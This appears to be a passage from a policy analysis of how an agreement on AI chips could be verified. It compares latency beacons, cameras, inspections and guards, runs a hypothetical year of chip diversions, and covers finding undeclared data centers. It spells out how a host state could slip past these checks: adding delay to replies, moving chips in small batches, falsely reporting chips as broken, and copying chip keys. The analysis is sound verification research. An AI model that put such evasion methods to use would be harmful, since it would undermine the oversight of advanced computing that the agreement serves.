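These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different opponents. A regulator overseeing thousands of foreign customers needs a cheap way to choose which ones to visit, and most of them could not copy a chip's key or build a secret data center. Delay checks suit that task even if a few capable smugglers evade them. Under an agreement between states, the opponent will usually be that capable, so Scher and Thiergart's order is safer.

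Concentrating chips at fewer sites strengthens the case for inspectors, because a verifier with ten large campuses to watch could station people at each one. Cost is unlikely to prevent this. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs for large-scale AI development would be similar or lower.

A first-line check also needs to produce few false alarms. At the 5 percent failure rate in the earlier probability example, checking 100,000 chips once a day from a distance would produce 5,000 false alarms daily, so the verifier would probably need beacons for this role.

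The verifier must also decide in advance what follows an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly burdensome steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at the suspect cluster, or partial penalties. The IAEA can report a state when it cannot verify compliance, even without proof that the state diverted material. In practice, it seems to reserve such reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. A rule that allows reports without proof would also help with chips, since a slow reply or silence never proves that a chip has moved.

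### If a state admits beacons, why not cameras?

A beacon that can distinguish the campus from the hidden building needs a sealed case, a direct cable to the servers and regular visits. A host state that accepts all this has already let foreign equipment and inspectors onto its most sensitive sites, so it could presumably accept cameras and serial-number checks too. These would prove more, because an inspector can see the chips, while a beacon only receives messages signed with their keys. They would also work with today's chips, most of which would need new firmware to send a beacon a fast timed reply.

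Advocates of beacons can answer that an inspector is slow, since a beacon can check every key every day. If reading a serial number takes one minute, one person would need more than 200 eight-hour days to count 100,000 chips. Sampling would reveal a large removal much sooner, but the 17,100 checks needed to find a loss of 16 chips would still take 36 days.

A beacon also reveals less than a camera or repeated visits. It exchanges short messages with each chip and times them. A camera in the hall can show how the operator arranges its racks, what network equipment it uses, and who works there and when. Repeated visits pose similar risks. Governments have accepted comparable exposure before. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and the inspected side escorted the visitors and supplied some of their equipment. However, a company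 with a valuable chip layout may resist more than a government that has already decided to sign.

The privacy argument for delay checks is weaker when the alternative is perimeter controls, because guards at the exits do not need to see the halls. They would have to search bags and vehicles, which is unpleasant for staff but reveals little about the computers. A host state worried about espionage might therefore prefer guards to beacons.

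The objection is largely right for a new agreement. Until chips can give fast and secure timed replies, counts and cameras would provide better evidence than beacons. After that, beacons would add a daily check of every chip's identity. Cameras cannot check identity, and inspectors can do so only slowly. Beacons would also reduce the number of visits and the amount of video a verifier needs, though somebody would still have to inspect the beacons.

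### One year at the example campus

Suppose the host state makes three attempts to remove 5,000 chips from the campus, each starting with all 100,000 in place. In March, it sends the chips to a site abroad, 1,000 kilometers away. In June, it moves them to the hidden building 15 kilometers away. In September, it moves them to its other declared campus, 20 kilometers away. It has slowed all replies slightly since January to disguise short moves, but it has not extracted any keys.

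| Arrangement | March: removal abroad | June: hidden building | September: other declared campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant landmarks only | Caught within days | Missed | Missed |
| Beacons at both campuses | Caught within days | Caught within about a week | Caught within a day |
| Beacons and inspections | Caught within days | Caught within about a week | Caught within a day |

With *distant landmarks only*, three servers 60 kilometers away challenge every chip once a day at a random time. In March, the moved chips take at least 6 milliseconds to answer, even at the speed of light in a vacuum, which is much longer than the verifier would expect from the campus. The verifier records 5,000 additional failures on the first day. A network fault might explain them at first, but few faults would affect the same chips for several days while the others answered normally. The verifier could conclude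 that the chips were missing, though not that they were abroad.

In June, the host state moves 200 chips a night for 25 nights. Each batch is offline for four hours and misses about 33 challenges, which is easy to overlook on a campus where about 500 chips may be out of service at any time. After each move, the replies take as long as before because the host state has adjusted the delay it added in January. The September transfer is just as hard to detect, so the registry still lists 5,000 chips at the wrong campus.

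With *beacons at both campuses*, a chip must answer its own campus's beacon in less than 100 microseconds. The chips moved to the hidden building in June can no longer do this. The first 200 failures might look like a maintenance problem, but by the end of the week 1,400 chips have stopped passing, and the verifier can ask to see them. The evidence is stronger in September, when the moved chips reply quickly to the other campus's beacon, which proves that the holders of their keys are there.

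The host state can still exploit the absence of visits. If it falsely reports 40 working chips as broken each month, it gains 480 in a year. This would roughly double the campus's normal replacement rate, an increase the state might blame on a faulty batch. The first month's 40 chips would already exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16. The state could also disconnect a beacon and claim that it had failed, and the verifier could not check.

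*Beacons and inspections* together close these gaps. The operator has to keep each broken chip until an inspector has seen it, and inspectors examine the beacons' seals on every visit. If the inspectors come only once a quarter, some cheating could last up to three months. This matters most if the host state has copied the keys of 5,000 chips. Devices holding those keys could pass every beacon check while the real chips finished the two-month training run described earlier. An inspector who chose 60 chips at random would probably pick at least one of the missing ones, but would have to look closely enough to recognize a substitute.

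Inspections without beacons would also catch all three removals if the visits were frequent and unannounced. With quarterly visits and a few days' notice, the host state could bring the 5,000 chips back for the count and then remove them again. Cameras or guards at the exits would make that much harder, so Scher and Thiergart add them where visits are too rare.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

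All three arrangements would miss a data center filled with chips that the state never registered. Baker and colleagues treat the search for such clusters as a separate task. They distinguish clusters hidden inside known data centers from those at secret sites, and the two call for different methods.

Inspectors can find a hidden room in a declared facility by comparing the building with its floor plan, preferably during construction. The IAEA does this at nuclear sites. A beacon would not reveal the room, because unregistered chips would not respond to it. A meter on the campus's power supply might show unexplained consumption, but a small cluster could be hard to notice on a campus with 100,000 chips.

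Tracking random samples of chips could give early warning of secret sites. If many sampled chips disappeared, the verifier would know that a hidden cluster was possible before it knew where to look.

The verifier could also rely on people to report secret sites. Baker and colleagues propose regular, private meetings between employees and the verifier, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. The more people know about a secret site, the more likely one of them will report it. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1 percent chance per year of telling the verifier. The chance of at least one report in a year is then about 40 percent with 50 such people and about 87 percent with 200. A host state would try to keep the group small and choose loyal staff, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI could reduce the number of people needed.

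Satellite images, construction records and information from suppliers can also provide leads. Even evading them is risky because, for example, few companies know how to build a data center under water, and their employees could report it. Once the verifier has a lead, it needs the right to visit the site. An agreement on AI chips could allow such visits from the start, instead of adding them after a failure as the nuclear system did.

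Delay checks can help inspectors trace the chips at a hidden site. If a satellite image leads them to a building with 5,000 working chips, and every registered chip has responded to its beacon that day, the chips in the building probably came from outside the registry. Inspectors would then check the records of factories, importers and scrap dealers. If 5,000 registered chips had instead stopped responding in June, inspectors would first go to the campus where those chips were registered.
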